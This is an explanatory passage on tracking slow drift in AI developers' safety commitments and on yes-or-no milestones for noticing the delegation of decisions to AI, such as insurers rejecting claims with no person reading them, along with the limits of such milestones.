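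Organisations leave written records too. In sociology, *normalization of deviance* means that an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules, usually because nothing has gone wrong yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes comparing successive versions of AI developers' safety documents. If developers are drifting, the wording should become more permissive and the clauses that let them relax a rule when competitors do should become more entrenched, whereas if they are learning, they should refine or strengthen the rules. The comparison is easy to make because the documents are public, but it only tracks what companies promise. The paper also acknowledges that its historical cases don't establish that AI companies are drifting.

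Yes-or-no milestones could make delegation to AI easier to notice, just as whether the lake froze made a slow trend easier to see. One milestone could be whether an insurer has rejected a claim without any employee reading it. Another could be whether a person still reads every job application at the country's largest employers. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the share of income that goes to workers, which they report has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. The milestone there might be the first year in which it falls below half. That is easier to grasp than a slow decline, but the share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so Kulveit and colleagues want economists to measure AI's share of the economy separately, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

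Milestones cost little money, but someone has to define them in advance and have the authority to check them. They miss everything that happens between one threshold and the next, and the attention they bring may last only weeks. They can also be too easy to satisfy. An insurer could keep one employee to click "approve" on 2,000 rejections a day and still officially answer yes to "Does a person decide every claim?"
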